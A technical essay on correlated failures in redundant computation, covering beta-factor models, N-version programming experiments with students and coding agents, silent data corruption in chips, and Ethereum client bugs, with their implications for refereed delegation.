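Reliability engineers often start from the causes of failure instead of the inputs. At a nuclear plant, for instance, debris in the water supply may disable several pumps at once. The *beta-factor model*, which dates from the 1970s, divides the failures of each unit into two groups. A fraction β have a cause that disables every unit, and the rest strike each unit independently. If each of k units fails with probability p, then

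Pr[all k fail] ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵏ

If p = 1% and β = 10%, two units fail together with probability 0.108%, and three with probability 0.1001%. Adding more units makes almost no difference because the probability cannot fall below βp, which is 0.1%. If failures were independent, three units would fail together with probability one in a million. Getting below that figure without making each unit more reliable would require reducing β to less than 0.01%.

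The beta-factor model describes a population whose difficulty function θ is 1 on a few inputs and has the same low value on all the others. For any population, E[θᵏ] approaches the share of inputs with θ = 1, on which every member is wrong, as k grows. In the earlier example, θ was never above 0.9, so E[θᵏ] approaches 0, but a client would have to hire dozens of provers to benefit from this.

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for equipment in American nuclear plants, using a more detailed model that counts how many units each event disables. For pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of the events in which a pump fails to start involve both pumps. The share is 1.5% for failures due to design, manufacture or installation, and 3.5% for those due to environmental conditions.

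The plant records also suggest that the beta-factor model is often too pessimistic in assuming that a common cause disables the whole group. Only 69 of the 405 common-cause events between 1997 and 2020 were complete failures. There is less reason for optimism about software, because a bug is present in every copy of a program from the start, whereas pumps mostly wear out one at a time. β is therefore 1 for identical copies of a deterministic program.

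### All wrong, mostly wrong, or wrong in the same way

Discussions of correlated errors often confuse how often all the provers are wrong, how often a majority is wrong, and how often the wrong answers coincide. The first example, with θ at 0.001 or 0.9, can show the difference between these rates if we also specify which wrong answers the provers give. Suppose each input has one tempting wrong answer, which a failing prover gives 80% of the time. Otherwise, it gives a wrong answer that no other prover gives.

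| Provers | All wrong | Majority wrong | All wrong with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.97% | 0.37% |
| 5 | 0.59% | 0.99% | 0.19% |
| 11 | 0.31% | 1.00% | 0.03% |

The majority does slightly worse as the group grows, because nine in ten members of the population fail on a hard input and a larger sample of them is more likely to contain a wrong majority. Eckhardt and Lee showed that this happens on any input where θ, the fraction of the population that fails on it, is above 0.5 and below 1. The probability that every prover is wrong still falls with each added prover, unless θ is 1.

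The difference can be large even when no input is that hard. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they assumed a distribution they thought reasonable. In that distribution, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail, and a single program fails about twice in ten thousand runs. A majority vote then needs 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently. Under the same distribution, the chance that every program fails drops below one in a billion with five programs. A client using refereed delegation could therefore hire five servers where a client relying on a vote would need 17.

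Of the three quantities, the probability that every prover is wrong matters most to a referee, because a single honest prover can win against any majority. Whether the wrong answers match determines only whether a dispute begins.

With two provers, both are wrong on 0.81% of inputs in the example. They give the same wrong answer on 0.52%, so there is no dispute, and different wrong answers on the other 0.29%. Exactly one prover is wrong on another 0.38%, so more than two-fifths of all disputes are between two wrong provers. A dispute is evidence that the input is hard, and a cautious client might hire more provers before trusting the winner.

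If the question has only two possible answers, provers that are all wrong necessarily agree. Every common-mode failure is then a shared error.

Studies of correlated errors measure different things, so their figures are not interchangeable. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) tests programs written by language models. It divides the failure rate of single programs by the rate at which both programs in a pair fail. For two provers, the rate at which both fail is the all-wrong probability. In the example above, the ratio would be 1.2, compared with 100 if the provers' errors were independent.

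Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems and measured how much majority voting improved reliability. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model had written all the programs, the share was below 30%. A referee would need to know how often at least one of the five programs was right, and these figures do not include that rate.

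Other researchers look at whether the wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than expected by chance. In the best-known test of independence, published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson counted the inputs on which at least two of 27 programs failed, which differs from all three of these quantities. If only two programs fail on an input, the other 25 could still win a dispute.

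## Experiments on programs written independently

Early advocates of N-version programming expected programs from separate teams to fail independently, or almost independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students write 27 versions of the same program from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine.

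The program belongs to an imaginary missile defence system. It receives up to 100 radar points and checks them against fifteen conditions, most of them geometric. One condition holds if there are three consecutive points that do not fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program combines the results and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, and a version failed if any of them differed from the output of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

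Knight and Leveson tried to keep trivial causes of agreement and disagreement out of the experiment. They rewrote the specification after an earlier study exposed ambiguities in it, and told the students not to discuss the work. Every student used the same supplied function to compare numbers to six significant digits, so that harmless rounding differences would not look like failures. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out common mistakes.

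They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs.

If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on an input with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fails and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of such inputs at 127, based on the measured failure rates. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. Eight versions failed together on two of these inputs.

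Taking the same class does not explain the excess, because all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version also failed on all 323.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a cosine changes very slowly near 0 and 180 degrees, so two different angles can have cosines that agree to six digits. When three points lie on a straight line, the angle at the second point is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

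A later study of the faults, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), found that mistakes with no apparent connection could also cause failures on the same inputs. Some inputs are special cases that cause trouble in several parts of the program at once, as we would expect if the difficulty function varies across inputs.

### The defence of N-version programming

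In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990), who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wrote that the results measured only the quality of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". In his account, N-version programming requires strict rules to isolate the teams and a coordinator who answers their questions in writing. He and his former students also objected that the program was small and the 200 acceptance tests too few. In their own experiment, with six versions in six languages, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

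Knight and Leveson answered their critics nearly five years after their first publication, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They point out that they too had isolated their programmers, some by 3,000 miles, and that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The result most damaging to the critics came from a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, which used a method close to UCLA's. The team, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, also rejected independence.

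The two sides also disagreed about how diverse the UCLA versions were. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, so that a voter could compare the versions partway through a run. Knight and Leveson argue that this made the designs practically identical. Refereed delegation involves a similar trade-off between comparability and diversity, since honest provers must match at every step.

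A better objection, suggested by Bishop (1995) in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, is that the missile problem may be close to a worst case because it hides so many internal errors. If a condition holds when *any* three points satisfy it, a program can misjudge one set of three and still give the right answer, provided that another set satisfies the condition. Whether a mistake shows in the output therefore depends on the rest of the input, which is the same for every version, so visible failures coincide even if the underlying mistakes are unrelated. Bishop reports that this masking could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently.

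Masking could thus account for much of what Knight and Leveson saw, but it does not justify the assumption, because a joint failure harms the client whatever its mechanism. The NASA program also gave little opportunity for masking, and voting among three of its versions still reduced failures only by a factor of about four compared with a single version.

Voting reduced the average failure rate in the 1986 experiment from 0.07% for one version to 0.004% for three, according to Knight and Leveson's reply. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several versions are more reliable than a single good one and worth the cost in the long run. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agree that the experiments support this, though only "on average".

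### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Few people repeated the experiment, partly because writing a program many times used to be expensive. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated it with AI agents in place of students. Five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) worked from the original specification, using 23 language models between them. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

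As in 1986, each programmer received 15 worked examples and the comparison function, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Forty-eight versions passed: 18 in Python, 17 in Rust and 13 in Pascal. Of the 21 rejected versions, 12 did not deliver the required program, 5 crashed and 4 gave wrong answers. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 versions that passed on a million random inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
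|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a vote among three versions | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but voting improved them only threefold, apparently because a large share of them contained the same geometrical mistake.

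Two of the fifteen conditions, numbers 9 and 14, depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the *minimum enclosing circle*, the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many versions instead computed the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three. The circumcircle is larger if the triangle has an obtuse angle; otherwise the two circles are the same. For example, a circle of radius 2 around (2, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 2.5. If the given radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a version with this mistake reports that they don't.

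The published counts suggest that 18 versions shared the mistake. They fit a pattern in which those 18 failed together on the same 419 inputs and two others shared ten failures. Ron and colleagues do not describe this pattern, but it reproduces both their average for three-version votes and the number of triples that never failed. The total of 429 therefore understates the dependence, since each input counts once whether two versions fail on it or 18. The Shape of Code gives slightly different counts for each language but also finds far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

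### A referee in place of the vote

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and found that a majority vote had no failures in 11,844 of them, or 68.5%. They did not consider a referee, but the calculation below uses their counts to estimate how well a perfect referee would do. A perfect referee finds the right answer whenever at least one of the three versions gives it.

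Since 27 versions never failed, a group of three has no version that is always right only if all three come from the other 21. There are 21 × 20 × 19 / 6 = 1,330 such groups, or 7.7% of the total. With a perfect referee, at least 92.3% of groups would be free of failures. If 18 versions did share the 419 failures, only the 816 groups drawn entirely from those 18 would fail. The average across all groups would drop to about 20 failures per million inputs, compared with 131 for the vote and 387 for a single version.

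The 1986 experiment also had 21 versions that failed at least once, but out of only 27, so up to 45% of groups of three lacked a version that was always right. However, no input caused more than eight versions to fail, so for every test input, any group of nine would have included at least one version that gave the right answer.

A real referee would find these programs harder to judge than two copies of one program, because separately written versions do not pass through the same states. On this task, the referee could instead check the points directly. If one version finds three points that do not fit inside the circle and another finds none, the first can output its points for the referee to check. This takes very little work, but the referee has to use the right circle.

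In the 816 groups that share the mistake, the referee would probably never reach that step. Versions that get only one true-or-false condition wrong produce the same 241 values, so no dispute begins.

### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

The agents' shared mistake appeared across languages and agent systems, although these differences were supposed to keep the versions independent. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both versions had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 out of 158 pairs from different agent systems. Codex was the exception, as none of its 11 admitted versions failed.

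That experiment used one specification and one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so it cannot separate their effects very well. Nogueira and colleagues could, because each of their twelve models wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt. The problems came from programming contests, and there were five languages and three prompts: a plain request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Among programs that passed basic tests, voting delivered these shares of the gain possible under independence:

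| Versions in the vote | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same language | 37% | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different prompts | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, changing the language helped somewhat, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. Which models were combined also made a large difference. Votes combining GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three versions and 69% with five. Most of the models were small or already dated when the study appeared, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current models.

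No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while voting between its programs and those of GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest pair, gave 0.97. With a perfect referee, adding weaker provers would not lower reliability, because it never raises the probability that every prover is wrong.

Programs that look different, or even fail differently, may still be based on the same misunderstanding. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, about how values connect on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 distinct patterns. Most of these patterns arose because the programs relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored its layout. Failures also overlapped more on inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed, such as the largest permitted size.

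Programs made deliberately different can occasionally fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming this in advance, but Bishop describes a case discovered afterward in two programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system. When a certain function failed in one program, it always produced a 1, and when the corresponding function failed in the other, it always produced a 0, so the two could never be wrong together. Nobody had planned this, and other pairs of faults in the same programs coincided far more often than expected by chance.

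### Faults in the specification

All the versions in these experiments started from the same document. Knight and Leveson considered whether it caused the common faults and concluded that it didn't, since the mistakes they found were errors of geometry and numerical analysis. Ron and colleagues put more weight on weaknesses in the specification, but their evidence is mixed. The circle conditions clearly state that the points must fit "within or on a circle" of the given radius, so programmers who computed the circumcircle misunderstood the geometry. The contest problems also had precise specifications with a single correct output, and failures still coincided.

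The ambiguity that Ron and colleagues found is in conditions 3 and 10, which compare an angle with a threshold. The specification lets the programmer measure the angle in either direction, on the assumption that the result will be the same. That is true of exact numbers, but the comparison function keeps only six significant digits. Two angles near 0.01 can differ in the sixth digit even though the corresponding angles measured in the other direction, near 6.27, are equal to six digits. A programmer can therefore follow the specification and still get a different result from the reference program.

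In older experiments, the specification was often the main source of common faults. Bishop cites a German study of reactor software in which the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing, because the tests had removed most of the coding mistakes but few of the faults caused by the specification. In another project, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a reactor protection program, and every fault found by comparing the finished versions came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements.

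An implementer cannot remove a specification fault by programming more carefully. He can only notice it and ask about it, and whoever owns the specification then has to correct it for everyone. Later N-version projects made this a formal procedure and sent each correction to all the teams. Bishop reports that one of these projects had no specification faults left after acceptance testing. Another option is to write several specifications, but they may not describe the same program.

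Comparing versions exposes an ambiguity in the requirements only if the programmers resolve it differently. In the three-country project they usually did. Five of the seven faults appeared in only one version, so a comparison could reveal them. The other two each appeared in two of the three versions, enough to win a majority vote, though a referee who read the requirements correctly could still have chosen the third.

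## Processor faults that give wrong answers without warning

Even a correct program gives the wrong result if the processor executes one of its instructions wrongly. A computer with a hardware fault often crashes or reports an error, and its operator can restart the job on another machine. In *silent data corruption*, a faulty processor produces a wrong result without signalling an error, so even an honest server sends the client a false answer.

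*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a storage service at Alibaba Cloud that kept reporting corrupted customer data. After weeks of debugging, engineers traced the reports to one processor that sometimes miscalculated checksums, the short codes the service used to check the data. The paper also reports that a machine at Meta occasionally computed the size of a file as zero, which caused a database to lose files.

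### How a chip can miscalculate

SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, attributes these errors to manufacturing defects that tests missed, aging, and slight differences in circuit speed between chips of the same design. A circuit has to settle on its output before the next tick of the chip's clock. A slow circuit may nearly always meet this deadline but miss it when the chip is hot, the voltage is low or the data take the longest route through the circuit. The units on a processor that execute instructions are called cores. In *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju and colleagues, 2021), Google engineers call a core that develops such errors "mercurial".

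Computers have long protected data in memory by storing a few extra bits with each word, calculated from its contents, and checking them when they read the word back. This catches a bit that flips in storage, but not a wrong result from the processor. If an arithmetic unit adds 3 and 4 and gets 8, the memory calculates check bits that match the 8 and stores both. The check can also miss errors in stored data. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a graphics processor (GPU) at ByteDance that flipped one bit of a stored number without triggering the memory's error correction.

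Most of these faults appear only under particular conditions. Wang and colleagues suspect the arctangent instruction in two of their faulty processors, because every test that used it could produce errors and all the others passed. Another processor failed one test only above 59°C, which is within its normal range, and several days of testing at lower temperatures found no errors. Yet another failed a test only after a different test had heated it.

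Whether a faulty processor gives a wrong answer also depends on the data. Lei and colleagues rescaled the two matrices in a multiplication that had gone wrong on a faulty GPU, and the errors appeared only within certain ranges of values. The fault was intermittent even with identical inputs. When they trained a small language model 50 times on this GPU, only one run diverged from the rest.

Wang and colleagues found that 99.9% of the wrong double-precision results were off by less than 0.02%, because the flipped bits were mostly in the fraction and rarely in the exponent. Errors this small could pass a comparison that allows a tolerance.

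### How many chips are faulty

Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors in 28 data centres over 32 months. The manufacturer supplied the 633 test programs and confirmed each reported fault. They found 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000. About nine in ten of these were caught before entering service, and regular tests found the remaining 0.348 per 10,000 afterwards. These rates are lower bounds, because the researchers also found faulty processors that the tests could not detect. They quote Google's estimate of a few faulty ("mercurial") cores per several thousand machines.

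AI chips, or accelerators, seem to be worse. Meta (2025) estimates about one silent fault per thousand devices and attributes this to their denser circuits. Cosmic rays and similar disturbances cause about one fault per million. Meta doesn't give a period for either rate, so they are only rough guides.

Graphics processors (GPUs) also tend to develop faults after entering service. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of service. The manufacturer's analysis pointed to electrical resistance drifting under heavy use. The sample is small, but it suggests that passing a test on arrival is weak evidence that a GPU will still work correctly a year later.

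Standard tests also miss many faulty chips. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic suite on eight machines that had corrupted training runs, and it identified two. All eight had passed stress tests before they went into service, so their faults were harder to detect than most. Meta's most thorough tests take 45 to 60 days to cover its whole fleet, so a newly defective chip can process customers' data for weeks before those tests reach it.

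How often a defective chip errs depends on what it is running. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that defective accelerators training models gave a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. Wang and colleagues found much higher rates for general-purpose processors, with errors more than once a minute in about half the combinations of a chip and a test it could fail. The measurements are compatible because Wang and colleagues counted only the tests that a given chip was known to fail.

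We can use these figures to estimate the risk to the student's job from the first section, which used a hundred computers for twelve hours. Suppose each computer has one accelerator. If one accelerator in a thousand is defective and errs once every 45 days, defective accelerators corrupt about 0.11% of such jobs. Lei and colleagues also monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents, or 0.06% for a job of 1,200 GPU-hours. The risk at each data centre is therefore around 0.1%.

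### How far a fault spreads

*SiliFuzz* (2021), which presents a system for finding processor defects, distinguishes *electrical defects*, which affect one or a few chips, from *logic bugs*, which belong to a chip's design and so affect every chip built to it. The distinction matters more to refereed delegation than the failure rate does. Suppose that an electrical defect corrupts the student's job at each data centre with probability 0.1%, and compare this with a logic bug that her job triggers with the same probability:

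| | Electrical defects | Logic bug |
|---|---|---|
| One server wrong | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two servers with the same chip model, both wrong | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Three servers with the same chip model, all wrong | 0.0000001% | 0.1% |
| Two servers with different chip models and unrelated bugs, both wrong | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

Two servers reduce the risk from electrical defects to one in a million. If both did fail, they would probably give different wrong answers, so the student would at least see a dispute. A second server with the same chip doesn't protect against the logic bug, because both servers produce the same wrong file.

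Logic bugs can therefore cause most of the cases where both servers are wrong, even if the bugs are rare. In the beta-factor model, if they cause only 1% of the student's 0.1% risk, two servers with the same chip are both wrong in about 11 jobs per million, and logic bugs account for 10 of those.

Electrical defects in chips of the same model are not quite independent either. Wang and colleagues found between 0.08 and 9.3 faulty processors per 10,000, depending on the model. If a client picks one of the study's nine models at random and hires two servers that both use it, the chance that both processors are defective is about 1.8 times what it would be if defect rates did not vary by model, though still under one in five million. The two processors with the suspect arctangent instruction were also the same model, and Wang and colleagues suspect that a type or batch of chips may share a weakness.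 If so, a job full of arctangents would be a hard input for that model, in the sense of the difficulty function.

The best-known logic bug is in Intel's Pentium processor. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that it sometimes divided incorrectly, because a lookup table in its division circuit lacked five entries. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give 1.33382, but the faulty chips returned 1.33374. Intel estimated that the fault affected one in nine billion random divisions. At that rate, a job with a billion divisions has about a 10% chance of triggering the fault. Two servers running the same job on faulty Pentiums would make the same mistake at the same step.

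Logic bugs still reach customers. In 2025, AMD disclosed that some forms of RDSEED, an instruction that supplies random numbers for cryptographic keys, could return zero far too often on its Zen 5 processors while reporting success. Comparing two servers' outputs would not expose this bug, because random numbers should differ between machines anyway. A refereed computation must be deterministic, so it cannot use the instruction, but servers might use it to create the keys that sign their messages.

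### Compilers and shared software

A fault can spread beyond one chip model through the compiler, the program that translates code into a chip's instructions. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. One sent requests to the wrong servers. Another was a misconfiguration of servers with Google's AI chips (TPUs) that sometimes made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a hidden bug in the TPU compiler that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

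The compiler bug was in an operation that picks out the most probable next words. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a summary of Anthropic's account, says the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). The bug came to light when Anthropic removed an earlier workaround that had hidden it. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), says that what appears to be the same bug affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 as well as Haiku 3.5.

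Two TPU servers with that compiler and the same batch size would probably have made the same mistake. Anthropic also runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which don't use the TPU compiler, so a copy on either could have exposed the mistake. But Anthropic's equivalence standards for its platforms don't promise identical bits, and a language model's outputs vary anyway. The company's tests missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the company's account, as quoted in *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025).

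Software faults don't always repeat exactly. ByteDance's monitoring also caught a bug in the training software that wrote data outside its allotted memory. The bug showed up when the system ran the same computation twice and got different results. Comparing results can therefore catch some shared bugs, but only those whose effects vary from run to run.

Using different hardware limits the spread of faults in chips and their compilers, but operators have a reason to keep their hardware uniform. Zheng and colleagues found that making training deterministic on ByteDance's clusters changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, whereas RepOps slows training considerably. Operators can therefore get comparable results with the least slowdown by using identical chips, which share the same logic bugs.

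### Two copies on one machine

Running both copies of a job on one machine would be cheaper still, but it would give up much of the protection against electrical defects. About half the faulty processors that Wang and colleagues examined had only one defective core, and in the rest every core was defective. Two copies on different cores of one processor would therefore both run on defective cores in about 1.8 cases per 10,000, more than a thousand times as often as copies on two separately chosen processors. This figure somewhat overstates the risk, because one core may err far more often than another on the same chip.

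Repeating a computation on the same chip can still expose an intermittent fault. During training, GPUs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later. Lei and colleagues compare the two results, which caught 12 of their 18 incidents. This comparison and a second kind of check together slowed training by only 0.86%. The comparison would miss a fault that gives the same wrong result every time. Zheng and colleagues report some defective GPUs that erred in every replay of the workload and others that erred in as few as one replay in a hundred million.

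A client who hires two cloud servers may not know whether they run on the same machine. Even if they run on separate machines in one building, a cooling failure could heat two defective chips at once. The error rate grew exponentially with temperature in six of the 27 processors that Wang and colleagues studied closely.

### Training runs that are too long to stay correct

For very large jobs, even independent faults are a problem. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Meta's count of six interruptions due to silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. If incidents occur at random and average six per run, only about one run in 400 has none. Two data centres that each did this training without correcting errors would both be wrong more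 than 99% of the time, and the referee would then accept the result from whichever erred later.

The true rate is probably higher, because Meta counted only corruption that interrupted the job, and just three of the 18 incidents at ByteDance caused a visible failure.

The client can recover most of the protection by comparing the servers' states at intervals, settling any dispute at once and having both servers continue from the winning state. With 1,000 intervals of about 78 minutes, each server errs in 0.6% of them, and both err in the same interval at least once in about 3.6% of runs. With 10,000 intervals, this risk falls to about 0.4%. The risk is about λ²/m, where λ is the expected number of incidents in the whole run and m is the number of intervals. These figures assume that the operators replace a faulty chip once a dispute exposes it. If they don't, it will probably err again, as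 every faulty GPU in the study by Lei and colleagues did.

Such errors may not matter to the client. Ma and colleagues trained models on 15 machines that had failed tests for silent corruption, then compared the results with those from healthy machines. They used a compiler that made all the healthy machines produce identical results. When they trained models from scratch, the weights from the faulty machines drifted away from the correct ones, but the loss, the usual measure of training progress, was nearly identical.

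They also trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks. Most of the resulting models did about as well as the correct one and disagreed with it no more than a model trained on the same data in a different order did. But one machine produced a model that got every question wrong on a task where the correct model scored 91%. A referee that demands exact results would reject all the altered models, including the useful ones, while a client watching only the loss might not notice the bad one before training ended.

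### What the referee sees

In a dispute, a server with a faulty chip looks just like a cheating server and loses in the same way. If the protocol fines the loser, an operator with a worn-out GPU pays the same fine as a fraudster. The operator learns from the dispute which step went wrong, which can help them find the faulty chip.

ByteDance does something similar inside its clusters, using a system described by Zheng and colleagues. When a training run behaves oddly, the system splits the cluster between two copies of the model and feeds them identical data. It compares hashes at a few points in the model to find the group of GPUs where the copies diverge, then replays the faulty step on that group and on a healthy one to find the first wrong number. The system has dealt with 40 incidents. Training usually resumes within an hour, before engineers have identified the faulty chip.

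Intermittent faults complicate a dispute because a server may have to repeat part of the work, as in *Verde*. If a server erred the first time but now computes correctly, its new hashes will agree with the honest server's but contradict its own earlier claim, so it still loses. Worse, a server that was right the first time may err when it repeats the work, defend a false state and lose to a cheating server. The referee can't detect this error, but in Nehab and Teixeira's tournament the server has committed to its whole trace in advance, so the server can check the repeated work against that commitment and try again before the deadline.

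The referee's own chip may also be faulty, but a random defect is unlikely to matter because the referee does so little work. A client can also repeat the disputed step on a second device. Ma and colleagues took a similar precaution by always running their comparisons on the healthy machine. On a blockchain, many computers execute the referee's program, so one defective chip should not change the ruling.

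A logic bug in the referee's chip is more dangerous. Suppose one data centre and the student's laptop both use the faulty Pentium, while the other data centre uses a different processor. The servers disagree, and the search correctly finds the faulty division. But the laptop gets the same wrong quotient as the first server when it repeats the division, so the student rejects the honest server. The student can avoid this by running the step on a chip of another design, or by doing the division in software with whole-number arithmetic. Software division is slow, but the referee has to do it only once.

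## Client diversity in Ethereum and the bugs clients have shared

Ethereum, a blockchain that processes payments and runs programs, is an N-version system in everyday use. Separate teams write its software in different languages from one specification, and whoever runs a computer on the network chooses which version to use. Each version is called a *client*, a different meaning from the client who delegates a task.

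Every computer on the network, or node, runs two clients. An *execution client*, such as Geth, Nethermind, Besu, Erigon or Reth, carries out the transactions in each new block. A *consensus client*, such as Lighthouse, Prysm or Teku, handles the votes on which blocks belong to the chain. Ethereum.org's guide *Client diversity* gives an early example of how having several clients helps. In 2016, attackers made Geth, by far the most popular client, perform a slow disk operation tens of thousands of times per block. Other clients, which did not have this weakness, kept the network running while Geth's developers fixed it.

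### One third, two thirds and one watcher

Nodes agree on the chain by voting. Anyone can become a *validator* by depositing 32 ether, the network's currency, as a stake. Validators vote once per epoch, a period of 6.4 minutes, and their votes count in proportion to their stakes. A checkpoint that wins votes from two thirds of the stake becomes *justified*. If the next checkpoint is also justified, the earlier one normally becomes *final*, and nodes will not reverse it. Validators that cast contradictory votes lose some or all of their stake, a penalty called *slashing*.

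The effect of a bug therefore depends on how much stake uses the faulty client and on whether the client stops or gives a wrong result:

| Stake using the faulty client | If the client stops working | If the client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one third | Finality continues | The valid chain becomes final |
| One third to two thirds | Finality stops | Neither chain becomes final |
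| More than two thirds | Finality stops | The invalid chain can become final |

After more than four epochs without finality, validators that miss their votes begin to lose stake at a growing rate, until those still voting hold two thirds of the remaining stake and finality can resume. This helps after an outage, but it is dangerous after a chain split. On each chain, validators voting for the other one count as absent and lose stake, so both chains could eventually become final.

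Refereed delegation can tolerate many more client failures than Ethereum's voting can. Let θ(x) now be the share of stake whose clients fail on block x. Ethereum's voting stops working properly once θ(x) passes one third, whereas a referee can reach the right answer as long as θ(x) is below 1 and somebody with a correct result challenges the wrong one. On an optimistic rollup, a *watcher* does this by recomputing each posted result and challenging the false ones. A watcher can act alone and needs hardly any stake, but won't detect an error if they run the same faulty client as the party posting the result, and adding more watchers who run that client doesn't help.

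### A shared configuration: Holesky

On 24 February 2025, developers activated the Pectra upgrade on Holesky, a test network. One part of the upgrade, EIP-6110, required execution clients to report the deposits of new validators. A client finds these deposits by reading the events that a program called the deposit contract logs. To do this, it needs the contract's address, which differs between networks.

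Geth, Nethermind and Besu had the wrong deposit contract address for Holesky. According to *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (Beiko and Havel, 2025), the faulty clients either used the main network's address or had none and defaulted to a string of zeros. These are different mistakes, but neither address is the contract's address on Holesky, so all three clients found no deposits. They then accepted a block that contained a deposit but listed none, and Erigon and Reth rejected it. The error message that users posted fits this explanation. The hash recorded in the block, which starts with e3b0c442, is the SHA-256 hash of an empty string, and the node that rejected the block had computed a different one.

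Most validators used one of the three faulty clients, so the invalid block became part of a justified checkpoint, one step short of finality. Tim Beiko of the Ethereum Foundation told developers that the valid chain had only about 10% of the stake, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025). Although the vote favoured the invalid chain, a single node running Erigon or Reth could have won a refereed dispute, provided that the referee had the right address.

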